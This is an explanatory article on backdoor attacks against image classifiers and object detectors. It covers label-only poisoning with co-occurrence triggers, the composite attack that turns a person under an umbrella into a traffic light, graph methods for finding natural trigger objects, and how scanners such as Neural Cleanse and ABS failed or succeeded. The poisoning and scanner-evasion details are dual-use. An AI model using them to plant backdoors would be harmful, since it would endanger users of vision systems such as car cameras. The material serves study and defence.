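# Clean-image backdoors triggered by objects that naturally appear together

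## Object detectors, backdoors and the difference between altered images and altered labels

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. The model errs in a chosen way when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger, and behaves normally otherwise. In image recognition, the usual trigger is a patch, a small pattern that the attacker stamps on a picture. In a clean-image backdoor, the attacker leaves the training pictures unaltered and changes only their labels. The trigger can then be a set of ordinary objects that happen to appear together (a co-occurrence trigger).

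A clean-image backdoor can be triggered by a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light appearing in the same scene. Given an unaltered photograph of a street with these three objects, a bus and a handbag, a model with this backdoor lists the other four objects but not the traffic light, even though the light is in plain view. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Clean-Image Backdoor*. They planted the first backdoor of this kind by changing only the training labels.

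### Two kinds of model and their annotations

A multi-label classifier outputs which classes are present in an image, but not where they are. The annotation for each training image is a row of zeros and ones, one digit per class. COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, has 80 classes in the version that Chen and colleagues used, so the street scene above gets five ones and 75 zeros. Changing the traffic light's digit from one to zero removes it from the annotation.

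An object detector also locates objects, and for each one it outputs a box, a class and a confidence between 0 and 1. Its training annotation lists every object separately, with a class and the coordinates of two opposite corners of a box. Removing a traffic light from the annotation means deleting its whole entry, and removing all the lights from a scene with three means deleting three entries.

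Annotating images for object detection takes a lot of hired labour. In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) had crowd workers first mark which categories an image contained, then put a cross on every instance, then trace its outline. The first step took about 20,000 hours of work and the second about 10,000. Tracing took more than 22 hours per thousand objects, for 2.5 million objects. A classifier needs only the first step. Eight workers did that step for each image, and a category counted as present if any of them marked it. One dishonest worker therefore could not have hidden a traffic light at that stage, but a firm that delivers the finished annotations could.

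### One picture through a detector

Liu, Anguelov and colleagues (2015), in *SSD*, built a detector that shows the steps plainly. It scales the picture to 300×300 pixels and lays six grids over it, from 38×38 cells down to a single cell. Each cell carries four or six boxes of fixed shapes, which gives

38²×4 + 19²×6 + 10²×6 + 5²×6 + 3²×4 + 1²×4 = 8,732

candidate boxes, also known as anchors. For every one of them the network computes a score for each class, a score for "background", and four numbers that shift and stretch the box to fit. Some other detectors, Faster R-CNN among them, work in two stages: they first propose regions that may contain something and then classify each region. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, treat the scored boxes of both designs alike, because both produce a large surplus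 before the final clean-up.

The clean-up starts with a low-confidence filter, which drops every box whose confidence is below a threshold. The threshold was 0.01 in the original SSD and is usually 0.05 according to *ODSCAN*, in which Cheng, Shen and colleagues describe a later tool that scans detectors for backdoors. Non-maximum suppression then removes duplicates by keeping only the more confident of two boxes that have the same class and overlap strongly. Overlap is measured as intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together.

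Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a bear and four candidate boxes, one labelled "kite" with confidence 0.01 and three labelled "bear" with confidences 0.02, 0.73 and 0.92. The filter removes the kite box and the least confident bear box. The two remaining boxes share 0.338 of the picture's area and together cover 0.463, so their overlap, the ratio of the two areas, is about 0.73. That exceeds the usual limit of 0.5, so the less confident box is removed, leaving one bear box. On COCO pictures, an average of eight of SSD's 8,732 boxes remain.

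A missing annotation does harm because of how SSD uses these candidate boxes in training. It matches each annotated object with the boxes that overlap it by more than 0.5, and treats all other boxes as background. If the traffic light's annotation is deleted, the boxes over the light become examples of background. SSD is especially likely to train on these boxes because it uses only the background boxes with the largest errors, at most three for each matched box, and a high traffic-light score where no light is annotated is a large error. This is an inference from the training rule, as Liu and colleagues were not considering attacks.

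### Patch triggers, from stop signs to whole scenes

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, made copies of training photographs of stop signs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on each sign, and changed the label to "speed limit". They then trained a Faster R-CNN detector on the originals and the copies together. Only the square distinguished the relabelled signs from the others, so the network learned to associate it with the false label. The detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with a square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model without the backdoor, so testing it on clean pictures would have given a buyer no reason to suspect a backdoor.

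BadNets tested a real stop sign with a Post-it note stuck on it, and the detector labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This was a single photograph, so it shows that the attack can work on a physical sign but not how often it does. Retraining the network on Swedish signs weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. Accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

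In a scene with many objects the attacker also has to decide what happens to the boxes. Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, worked this out for several goals, with "person" as the class under attack:

- To hide people, they stamped a patch on each person and deleted that person's box from the annotation.
- To invent a person, they stamped a patch at a random spot and added a "person" box around it.
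- To turn other objects into people, they stamped a patch on each object and rewrote its class, leaving the coordinates alone.

They altered 20%, 10% and 30% of the training images respectively. Making the detector report a person who wasn't there worked more than 95% of the time with both detectors and both datasets. Hiding people worked 55 to 80% of the time, and changing the class worked 59 to 88% of the time. Their explanation is that the network only has to recognise the patch to report a nonexistent person, but the patch has to cancel a real person's features to hide them. The patches did not simply cover people up, since the same patches hid fewer than 5% of people from clean models.

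Research on detectors has remained thin since then. *BadDet+* (2026) still describes their backdoors as relatively unexplored next to those of classifiers.

### Three effects

The victim class is the class that the backdoor makes the model get wrong, and the target class is what the model reports instead. Write D(x) for the final list of boxes that a detector returns for a triggered picture x, and b for the true box of the victim object. Slightly simplified, the definitions of Cheng and colleagues are:

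- **Disappearing attack:** (b, victim class) is not in D(x). In the street scene, the traffic light is missing.
- **Misclassification attack:** (b, target class) is in D(x). The car comes out as a truck, in the right place.
- **Appearing attack:** (b′, target class) is in D(x), where b′ is a place with no such object. The output contains a truck that is not there. *ODPure* (2026) has the name "object generation" for this.

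For a multi-label classifier, the attacks can be defined without bounding boxes. A disappearing attack changes a one to a zero, an appearing attack changes a zero to a one, and a misclassification attack does both. An appearing attack is therefore simpler to plant in a classifier than in an object detector, because the attacker doesn't have to choose a location for the false truck.

### Measuring an attack

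Suppose an attacker relabels 150 of 10,000 training images, a poisoning rate of 1.5%. A tester then collects 200 new pictures that contain the trigger, and the model omits the traffic light in 180 of them, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 90%. Clean models also miss traffic lights. If a clean model omits the light in 20 of the same pictures, the backdoor accounts for about 80 of the 90 percentage points. Chan and colleagues counted boxes instead of pictures, so a photograph with five people counts five times as much in their rates as a photograph with one.

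An attacker also needs ordinary accuracy to stay high. The standard score is mean average precision (mAP). Suppose a test set contains three traffic lights and a detector returns four boxes for that class, which in descending order of confidence are right, wrong, right and right. A box is right if its class is correct and its overlap with the annotated box reaches a threshold, commonly 0.5. The share of boxes that are correct so far is 1/1 at the first correct box, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third. In the simplest version of the score, the average precision for traffic lights is the mean of these shares, 0.81. If cars score 0.90 and people 0.84, the mAP over the three classes is 0.85. The calculation is the same for a multi-label classifier, except that images are ranked instead of boxes.

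Damage to one class barely changes an average over many. With 80 classes, an 8-point fall in average precision for traffic lights lowers the mAP by 0.1 points. A patch backdoor may not lower it even that much, because a clean test set contains no patches. A co-occurrence trigger does appear in clean test images, and a tester who checked those images would find the errors, but the overall score doesn't show which images to check.

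### Who changes what

| Attack | Training images | Labels | What an inspector can find in the data | How the trigger gets into a later picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (dirty-label) | Attacker stamps a patch on some | Attacker falsifies them on the same images | A patch and a wrong label | Attacker places the patch |
| Clean-label | Attacker stamps a patch on some | All stay correct | A patch with a correct label | Attacker places the patch |
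| Clean-image, with a co-occurrence trigger | All stay untouched | Attacker falsifies them where the trigger objects appear together | An ordinary photograph with a wrong label | Attacker stages the scene, or it arises by itself |

Despite their similar names, clean-label attacks alter only the training images, and clean-image attacks alter only the labels. In *Attacking by Aligning*, a clean-label attack on object detectors, Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023) scattered patches over the empty background of training images and left every annotation unchanged. The detector learned to treat the patch as background, so it no longer detected objects with a patch on them. They report success rates above 92% with 5% of the images altered. Comparing labels with objects would not reveal this attack, but looking for odd patterns in the images might. A clean-image attack adds no patterns to the images, but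 comparing labels with objects might reveal it.

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) questions whether a co-occurrence trigger makes a real backdoor, because the attacker cannot add the trigger to an arbitrary picture and depends on pictures that already contain the right objects. The paper's own label-only attack uses a numerical property of the pixels in one corner of the image as its trigger, which an attacker can later produce with a faint alteration. It also works on classifiers that assign a single label to each image, where a combination of labels cannot occur.

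The objection that the attacker has less control over when the error happens is correct, but it matters less for a car's camera. A pedestrian, a car and a traffic light appear together at many junctions without anyone arranging it, so the error may happen far more often.

### The hired annotator and the model supplier

Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who works for, or runs, an outside labelling service. The attacker can change some of the labels but cannot alter the images, and neither chooses nor knows the network or the training procedure. Because the attacker cannot add images either, the poisoning rate depends on how many images in the collection already contain the chosen objects.

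A model supplier has far more freedom. Gu and colleagues describe two such attackers, a contractor who trains a network to the customer's order and a stranger who puts a finished network online for others to download. Either can alter images and labels, adjust the training until the backdoor works, or set the network's weights by hand. A supplier can also plant a co-occurrence trigger by relabelling. Chan and colleagues assume an attacker with an intermediate level of control, who publishes a poisoned dataset, including the images, but has no part in the training.

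Defenders also differ in what they can check. A company that hires annotators has both the pictures and the labels and can compare them, while a company that downloads a model may have neither. For ODSCAN, Cheng and colleagues assume the defender has access to the model's weights and about 20 clean pictures per class, but no example of the trigger.

### Searching a finished model for a patch

A defender in that position can still search for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave consistently. This is trigger inversion, and Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, gave it its basic form, for classifiers that assign one label per image. They write the stamping of a patch as

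x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

where x is the clean picture, p is a pattern of colours, and m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Where m is 0 the picture stays as it was, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. The attacker knows m and p. The defender picks a label t and looks for a mask and a pattern that make the following sum as small as possible over a set of clean pictures:

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

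Here f(x′) is the model's output for the stamped picture, and ℓ is large when that output differs from t. The first term is low when the pattern makes the model classify every picture as t. The second term, the sum of the mask's values, penalises large masks. The weight λ balances the two, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the model classifies more than 99% of the clean pictures as t once they are stamped.

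For almost any label, some pattern will push all pictures into that class, just as covering enough of a handwritten 7 will turn it into a 4. A pattern is therefore evidence of a backdoor only if it is small. A clean model requires a large change, but in a model with a patch backdoor, a change no larger than the patch is enough. So the method runs one search per label and tests whether any mask is unusually small.

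Suppose five labels need masks of size 60, 70, 75, 80 and 12. The median is 70, and the distances from it are 10, 0, 5, 10 and 58, with a median of 10. The last label's anomaly index is its distance, 58, divided by 1.4826 × 10, or 3.9. The constant 1.4826 puts the result on the scale of a normal distribution. A label counts as backdoored if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

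All six backdoored models in the original tests scored above 3, and all their clean counterparts scored below 2. The recovered patterns were often smaller than the real ones. For handwritten digits, the search found a mask of size 12 where the attacker had used 16, and for one face-recognition model it found one of size 311 where the original was 3,481. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, the method flagged the right label but also 23 wrong ones.

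The test relies on attackers keeping the trigger small to avoid notice. The patches that Wang and colleagues planted covered about 1% of the image, and those in two models from other researchers covered 7%. A pedestrian, a car and a traffic light can fill much more of a street scene without looking out of place.

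## A person under an umbrella reported as a traffic light: the composite attack of 2020

In *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020) built triggers from classes the model already recognises, so a trigger can be as large as any other object in the picture. One of their detectors labels a person holding an umbrella overhead as a traffic light. One of their face-recognition models identifies two particular men correctly when each is alone, but outputs a third man's name when both are in the picture. If a building used that model to control entry, the two men could get in together under the third man's name.

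### Why a combination can work as a trigger

A classifier that assigns one label per picture first computes a raw score, or logit, for every class. A function called softmax then turns the logits into shares that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Suppose a picture shows an aeroplane and a car, and the logits are 8 for "aeroplane", 7.5 for "car" and 1 for "bird". The shares are 62%, 38% and less than 0.1%. The model answers "aeroplane", although the logit for "car" is almost as high.

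The composite attack relies on the fact that when features of two classes are present, a model gives both classes a large logit, even if it only ever outputs one of them. The network can therefore already detect that an aeroplane and a car are both present, and the attacker only has to train it to give a new answer in that case. Lin and colleagues picture the classes as regions on a map. The backdoor reassigns the strip between "aeroplane" and "car" to "bird" and leaves the rest of both regions unchanged, so the model still classifies ordinary aeroplanes and cars correctly.

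### Montages and their seams

In a collection with one object per picture, no picture shows both trigger classes, so the attacker has to make pictures that do. Lin and colleagues wrote a program called a mixer to do this. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel pictures in which the object fills almost the whole frame, the mixer splits an aeroplane picture and a car picture at random and joins half of each. For face photographs, it cuts out one person's face and pastes it next to another's, limiting how much the two overlap. The attacker labels each combined picture as the target class, which is "bird" for CIFAR-10.

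Training on only these montages and ordinary pictures plants the wrong backdoor. Every montage has a seam, a straight line where the pixel values jump, which ordinary pictures lack. The network can learn to label every montage "bird" from the seam alone, ignoring the aeroplane and the car. Lin and colleagues therefore add "mixed samples", which are montages of two pictures from the same class with the correct label, such as two half cars labelled "car". Seams then appear in every class, so they no longer predict "bird".

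The CIFAR-10 model trained on 25,000 ordinary pictures, 25,000 mixed samples and 5,000 poisoned montages. Its attack success rate was 80.8%. Without the mixed samples, the rate rose to 98.4%, but a scanner then recovered a straight line as the trigger, and adding that line alone made the model assign every clean test picture to the target class. The test montages also had seams, so the 98.4% partly reflects the model's response to the seam. Leaving out the ordinary pictures instead of the mixed samples lowered accuracy from 82.4% to 78.7% and also let the scanner detect the backdoor.

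An attacker can also start from a finished clean model and retrain only its last layers. Retraining one of the seven trainable layers gave a success rate of 22.5%, three gave 62.8% and five gave 77.0%.

### Four classifiers

Lin and colleagues tried the attack on seven tasks. Four used classifiers that give each input a single label. The attack succeeded 80.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 objects, 85.6% on German traffic signs, 86.3% on the faces of 1,283 people, and 89.2% on news texts sorted by topic. Accuracy on normal inputs fell by at most 1.2 points. The attack on the face model required only 467 poisoned montages among about 600,000 pictures. For the news model, which had just four topics, 9% of the training data had to be poisoned.

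In these tests the input contained only the trigger. Lin and colleagues also tried a harder case for faces and news. In the face version, the two trigger faces appeared in the background of a photograph of somebody else, and the model misidentified that person 81.7% of the time. The equivalent figure for news was 84.1%. Triggers of three and four people worked nearly as well as pairs, at 85.0% and 83.6%.

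Most of the test pictures came from the same mixer as the training pictures, which favours the attack. As a check, Lin and colleagues assembled 18 face pictures by hand in Photoshop, nine with the trigger alone and nine with another person present. The backdoor worked on eight of the first nine and seven of the second. Eighteen pictures are too few for a reliable rate, but the results suggest that the model had learned more than the mixer's style.

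### Three sets of detectors

Photographs for object detection usually show several objects, so the attacker can look for the combination instead of assembling it. Lin and colleagues compared the annotated boxes of every pair of objects in a photograph, counted which classes often occur together, and wrote a rule that the boxes must satisfy. The umbrella rule has four conditions:

- The umbrella's centre is above the top edge of the person's box.
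- The person's centre lies between the umbrella's left and right edges.
- The two boxes overlap by more than 0.07.
- The person's box has between 0.6 and 2.4 times the area of the umbrella's, so that both are at about the same distance from the camera.

A person standing next to a folded umbrella doesn't satisfy the rule, so the detector should behave normally. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph but don't report how often it does in such cases.

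They trained YOLOv3-SPP, a detector that, like SSD, scores all its candidate boxes in one pass. They used COCO and two older collections, VOC, which has 20 classes, and ILSVRC, from which they kept 60 of the 200 classes. Poisoned photographs made up on average 0.7% of the training data for COCO, 1.1% for VOC and 0.2% for ILSVRC. For each collection, they tested the attack on 290 photographs in which the trigger occurred naturally.

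| Collection | Trigger | Rule for the boxes | Target | mAP, clean model | mAP, backdoored model | Attack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Person holding an umbrella overhead | The four conditions above | Traffic light | 0.568 | 0.566 | 0.769 |
| COCO | Person walking a dog | Dog low and within the person's width, slight overlap, similar distance | Stop sign | 0.568 | 0.567 | 0.750 |
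| COCO | Cake and knife | Overlap above 0.017 | Bowl | 0.568 | 0.569 | 0.645 |
| VOC | Person walking a dog | As for COCO, without the distance condition | Motorbike | 0.737 | 0.736 | 0.654 |
| VOC | Chair and dining table | Overlap above 0.133 | Bicycle | 0.737 | 0.731 | 0.697 |
| ILSVRC | Person with a tie | Tie inside the person's box, overlap above 0.01 | Hot dog | 0.646 | 0.640 | 0.551 |
| ILSVRC | Keyboard and mouse | Centres closer than the keyboard's width plus height | Toaster | 0.646 | 0.624 | 0.521 |

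For detectors, Lin and colleagues report the attack scores in the last column as mAP on triggered photographs, measured against the attacker's false targets with a required overlap of 0.5. A missed target, a badly placed box and a confident false alarm all lower the mAP, so a score of 0.769 doesn't mean that the umbrella produced a traffic light in 76.9% of the scenes.

This also affects the paper's overall result, an average success rate of 76.5% with an average accuracy loss of 0.5%. The 76.5% is the mean of four classifier success rates, which average 85.5%, and three detector mAP values, which average 64.5%. Lin and colleagues attribute the low ILSVRC scores to wrong and missing annotations in that dataset.

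The researchers also compared natural photographs with montages as training material for the umbrella backdoor. Natural photographs gave an attack score of 0.769 and montages 0.727, with almost the same ordinary accuracy. Natural scenes also have no seams, so the attacker does not need mixed samples.

In all seven detector backdoors, the detector gets the trigger objects themselves wrong. Lin and colleagues did not try to make a pair of objects change the class of a third one, such as a car beside the person with the umbrella. They argue that a detector classifies each object independently, so adding objects elsewhere cannot affect its classification. They did not test this, and the argument isn't conclusive, because a detector computes each box's scores from features that also cover some of the surroundings.

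### Two scanners that found nothing

Lin and colleagues gave Neural Cleanse a full validation set and averaged ten runs per model. The anomaly index was 1.26 for the backdoored CIFAR-10 model and 1.37 for a clean one. For traffic signs, it was 1.60 and 1.57. All four values are below the alarm threshold of 2. The scan of the face model had not finished after four days. The smallest pattern the search found was about as large in a backdoored model as in a clean one, and the same held for ten other models they inspected. They attribute this to the attack adding no new feature that could serve as a shortcut to the target class.

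The second scanner, ABS (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), examines the inside of the network. It sets a single neuron's activation to a range of values and records how the outputs change. A neuron is suspect if a high activation greatly raises the output for one class, whatever the input shows. Some neurons in clean models do this too, because they respond to a distinctive feature such as a deer's antlers. ABS therefore uses the suspect neuron to reconstruct a trigger and measures the share of clean pictures that the model assigns to the target class when this trigger is added. In the original tests, on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, ABS detected more than 90% of the backdoors in most settings, using only one clean picture per class.

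For typical patch backdoors, the reconstructed trigger changes the model's prediction on more than 90% of clean pictures. For the composite backdoor on CIFAR-10, the figure was 22%, slightly less than the 24% for a clean model. Lin and colleagues found that a patch raises some activations far above their usual level, while the composite trigger causes no obvious rise.

ABS was poorly suited to detecting this attack because Liu and colleagues assume that one neuron is enough to raise the model's output for the target class, and they explicitly exclude attacks that need combinations of triggers. Two of them, Yingqi Liu and Xiangyu Zhang, also co-wrote the composite attack paper.

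Lin and colleagues write that neither Neural Cleanse nor ABS detected any of the backdoors, but the scans covered only a few of the models. Neural Cleanse completed its scans for two tasks, and the available version of ABS ran only on CIFAR-10. Lin and colleagues scanned none of the object detectors.

They also sketched a defence. The defender mixes random pairs of test pictures and counts how often the model assigns each class. If mixtures with aeroplanes and mixtures with cars are both classified as "bird" unusually often, the model is suspect. This separated six backdoored CIFAR-10 models from four clean ones. But the defender has to know which kind of mixer the attacker used, since the signal was weak with a different one. The method also covers only pairs, and with 80 classes there are 3,160 possible pairs and 82,160 possible triples.

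### Features that do not fit the answer

A montage of an aeroplane and a car may get the label "bird", but the network's internal activations still come from the aeroplane and the car. Two later methods check for this mismatch.

In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) look for the attack in the inputs. A layer of the network produces many feature maps, each of which records how strongly one feature is present at each position. Multiplying two maps position by position and adding up the products gives a number that is large when the two features occur in the same places. For maps (2, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 3), the number is 2 + 0 + 3 = 5. The Gram matrix is the table of these numbers for all pairs of maps. Their method, Beatrix, also computes Gram matrices from higher powers of the map values, which emphasise the largest values.

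Beatrix uses about 30 clean pictures per class to estimate the usual range of every entry. When the model labels a new picture "bird", Beatrix adds up how far the picture's entries fall outside the range for birds. In a test on CIFAR-10 with the same aeroplane-and-car trigger, it detected 92.1% of the poisoned pictures at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It also identified "bird" as the only compromised class.

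This is a good result, but it addresses a different problem, because Beatrix can't detect anything until it receives triggered pictures, while Neural Cleanse and ABS examine a model in advance. CIFAR-10 also has no natural scenes with an aeroplane and a car, so the poisoned pictures were montages again. The network may respond unusually to a picture just because it is stitched together from two halves, so the test doesn't show how much a natural scene would stand out.

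*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), by contrast, checks finished models. A scanner could allow larger triggers, but it would then find them in clean models too. In one clean model, adding a small patch with a junco's eye and beak makes the model classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos. Nobody planted this trigger, which consists of the features that distinguish the two birds. EX-RAY takes a trigger that another scanner has reconstructed and tests whether it is natural in this way.

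To do so it splits the network into a first part g, which produces feature maps, and a second part h, which turns them into an answer. For a picture v of the victim class V and a picture t of the target class T, it searches for the smallest mask M, with one value between 0 and 1 per feature map, such that

h(M·g(v) + (1 − M)·g(t)) = V

h((1 − M)·g(v) + M·g(t)) = T

Swapping the marked feature maps between the two pictures also swaps the model's predictions. EX-RAY computes one mask between the victim and target classes and another between victim-class pictures with and without the trigger. If the two masks largely match, EX-RAY classifies the trigger as natural.

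Suppose there are five maps, the first mask is (0, 1, 0.5, 0, 1) and the second is (1, 0, 0.5, 0.7, 0). The overlap is the sum of the smaller values at each position, which is 0.5. The smaller mask sums to 2.2, and the overlap would have to exceed 80% of that, or 1.76, for the trigger to count as natural. EX-RAY therefore treats the trigger as planted, unless a further check shows that each mask can replace the other. In one composite model, the reconstructed trigger had wheels and the target class was "bird", so the two masks had little in common.

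The first test covered five CIFAR-10 models with composite backdoors and 20 clean ones. ABS, with a size limit of 600 of the 1,024 pixels, flagged all 25. EX-RAY kept the five correct alarms and reduced the false ones from 20 to four. In the published version, *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with 100 backdoored and 100 clean classifiers across five datasets. ABS alone found 71 of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 45 clean models, even with the best size limit chosen for it. Adding EX-RAY raised the number of backdoors found to 92 and reduced the false alarms to 21.

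That is a clear improvement, but 21 false alarms per 100 clean models is still a lot. If one downloaded model in 100 had such a backdoor, about 21 of every 22 alarms would be false.

The replies by Ma and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues both concern classifiers with one label per picture. Neither group tried its method on the umbrella detector or any other composite detector. Applying either method to these detectors would take more than a change of dataset, because both methods compare pictures that each have a single class, and a street photograph contains objects of many classes.

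### An attacker who runs the training

Lin and colleagues assume the attacker knows the network, has the training set and does the training. For the classifiers, the attacker also adds montages to the data and an extra term to the training loss, which a hired annotator could not do.

The detectors trained on natural photographs come much closer to a clean-image backdoor. The photographs did not have to be altered, and Lin and colleagues trained these detectors with the same settings, such as the learning rate, as the clean ones. So a dishonest annotator might have been able to plant the same backdoors. But the paper does not test an attacker who can change only labels and has no control over the training, so the composite attack is a forerunner of the clean-image backdoor rather than an example of one.

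## Trigger objects already present in ImageNet and Open Images

Lin and colleagues chose the umbrella and the dog-walker after counting how often objects appear together in photographs. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, turned this kind of count into a search method. They asked whether large public collections already contain enough photographs of objects together to train a backdoor by changing only the labels.

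Wenger and colleagues said they wanted to supply research data. In a physical backdoor, the trigger is a real object in front of the camera, and researchers studying these backdoors had to take their own photographs containing the trigger. One earlier collection of about 3,000 pictures in ten classes took months to make. Wenger and colleagues trained only classifiers that give each picture a single label, not multi-label classifiers or object detectors.

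Their trigger is a single object, such as a pair of jeans. It still has to appear with other objects in the training photographs, because the model must learn to misclassify a guitar when jeans are in the picture and classify it correctly when they are not.

### From photographs to a graph

A good trigger object appears with many other classes, and often with each of them. The method looks for such objects in five steps:

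1. Draw a point, or vertex, for every class in the collection.
2. Connect two classes with an edge if they appear in the same photographs, and give the edge a weight equal to the number of those photographs.
3. Rank the classes by how central they are in the graph. The most central ones are the candidate triggers.
4. For one candidate, keep only the classes directly connected to it, and delete the weak edges between them. The threshold was 15 photographs.
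5. From the remaining classes, pick as many as possible with no edge between any two of them. This is called an independent set.

Wenger and colleagues used four measures of centrality. Degree counts a vertex's edges. Betweenness counts how often a vertex lies on the shortest path between two others. Closeness is high when the paths from a vertex to all others are short. Eigenvector centrality is high when a vertex's neighbours are also central. Each measure can be computed with or without edge weights.

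The last step is there because each photograph gets only one label. If motorcycles and helmets often share a photograph, the network may link the helmet, as well as the jeans, to the target class, which weakens the backdoor and lowers ordinary accuracy.

### The jeans graph by hand

In Wenger and colleagues' example from Open Images, jeans appear with scarves, skateboards, guitars, high heels and motorcycles, in 81 to 268 photographs per pair. The smaller graph below uses some of these classes with invented counts, plus a helmet class to show how a class drops out.

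| | Guitar | Motorcycle | Skateboard | Scarf | Helmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jeans** | 150 | 110 | 260 | 100 | 90 |
| **Guitar** | | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| **Motorcycle** | | | 4 | 0 | 70 |
| **Skateboard** | | | | 0 | 45 |
| **Scarf** | | | | | 0 |

Jeans have five edges, so their degree is 5. Motorcycle, skateboard and helmet have a degree of 3, and guitar and scarf have a degree of 2. When the edge weights are added up, jeans score 150 + 110 + 260 + 100 + 90 = 710, far ahead of skateboard with 260 + 4 + 45 = 309. Betweenness separates jeans from the other classes even more clearly. Six pairs of classes, such as guitar and motorcycle, have no edge between them, and the shortest path for all six runs through jeans. No other class lies on a shortest path between two others.

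With jeans as the trigger, the threshold of 15 deletes the edges between guitar and scarf (12) and between motorcycle and skateboard (4). Helmet remains connected to motorcycle (70) and skateboard (45). The largest independent set is therefore guitar, motorcycle, skateboard and scarf.

Finding the largest set is easy with five classes but NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast on every large graph. Wenger and colleagues use a quicker method that stops when no further class can be added to the set. If it started with helmet, it would end with helmet, guitar and scarf, one class fewer than the largest set.

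The attacker then picks a target label, say "guitar". Photographs of motorcycles without jeans keep the label "motorcycle", while the 110 with jeans get the label "guitar". The attacker relabels photographs of skateboards and scarves in the same way.

### Fences, doormats and wheels

ImageNet has 1,000 classes but normally only one label per picture, so Wenger and colleagues generated the missing labels with existing software. Open Images, with about 1.7 million pictures, already has human-checked labels for several objects per picture. Wenger and colleagues note that the graph can only be as good as these labels.

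Wenger and colleagues kept a trigger only if it could be used against at least five classes, each with 200 or more photographs without the trigger and 50 or more with it. They also discarded triggers such as "man", "woman" and "human hand", because people appear in so many photographs that the backdoor would often activate by accident. A trigger made of several objects avoids much of this problem, since a person appears with a car and a traffic light in fewer photographs. But they studied the use of several triggers together only through a statistical analysis of the classes.

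They report the number of usable triggers as curves and not as one total. Each centrality measure found at most a few dozen in either collection, and fewer when a trigger had to cover more classes. The measures mostly agreed on which objects were good triggers but differed on the classes that went with them. These are the top triggers by betweenness:

| Collection | Trigger | Some of the classes it could be used against |
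|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Jeans | Clog, moped, Siberian husky, photocopier |
| ImageNet | Chain-link fence | Tiger, cougar, red wolf, baseball player |
| ImageNet | Doormat | Loafer, beagle, golden retriever, guinea pig |
| Open Images | Wheel | Train, airplane, wheelchair, ambulance |
| Open Images | Jeans | Guitar, motorcycle, umbrella, horse |
| Open Images | Chair | Book, lamp, swimming pool, Christmas tree |

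Many of these pairings, such as tigers behind fences and dogs on doormats, reflect where people take photographs. The attacker doesn't control which pairings occur. Anyone who chooses class combinations in COCO is likewise limited to those its photographers happened to capture.

### Models trained on the relabelled photographs

Most tests used ten classes, at least 250 clean photographs per class and a poisoning rate of 20%, which comes to about 625 relabelled photographs if each class has exactly 250 clean ones. That rate is high compared with the 0.7% of COCO that Lin and colleagues poisoned for their detectors. Wenger and colleagues retrained the last layers of a ResNet50 network already trained on ImageNet, so the network could recognise many everyday objects before training on any false labels.

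For Open Images, they averaged the results over three triggers and several target classes:

| Training data | Accuracy without the trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No false labels | 79% | 0% |
| False labels, classes may overlap | 58% | 63% |
| False labels, classes from an independent set | 72% | 68% |

The independent set improves both figures. Part of the low 58% may be unrelated to the backdoor, because a photograph of a motorcycle and a helmet has two correct labels and the classifier can give only one.

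A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect could well notice the fall from 79% to 72%, which Wenger and colleagues describe as small. They are also generous in describing their models as behaving equivalently to those trained on hand-made collections. The hand-made collection they use for comparison gave 89% accuracy and an attack success rate of 84%, but its task was easier, with household objects as classes and a bright sticker as the trigger. Jeans are a harder trigger because they vary in colour and cut and may be half hidden behind a guitar.

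The choice of centrality measure made some difference. Closeness gave the best results on Open Images, but its two largest sets had only six and seven classes, which makes classification easier than with ten. Betweenness was the most consistent across both datasets.

The backdoor also worked in different networks. With jeans from Open Images as the trigger, the attack success rate was 75% for ResNet (77% accuracy), 69% for VGG16 (69% accuracy), 67% for DenseNet (74% accuracy) and 61% for Inception (70% accuracy). A higher poisoning rate made the attack more successful.

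This is almost a clean-image backdoor, but the attacker also chooses the classes and photographs in the training set, which a hired annotator cannot do. Wenger and colleagues did find similar results when they poisoned only some of the classes in a larger set. The false labels are also more obvious than in a multi-label collection. A motorcycle photograph whose only label is "guitar" is plainly mislabeled, while a street scene annotated for 80 categories is still mostly labeled correctly if one object is left out.

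### Five defences against a pair of jeans

Wenger and colleagues ran five defences on models trained with the six triggers in the table above. For Neural Cleanse, the score is the share of models in which it flagged the correct target class. For the other four, it is the share of poisoned pictures they identified.

| Defence | What it looks for | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A small pattern that pushes every picture into one class | 16% |
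| Activation Clustering | Training pictures of one class whose internal activations form two groups | 9.7% |
| Spectral Signatures | Training pictures whose activations stand out from the rest of their class | 65.0% |
| STRIP | Pictures whose predicted class stays the same even after heavy distortion | 4.0% |
| SentiNet | The region of a picture that decides the prediction | 56.9% |

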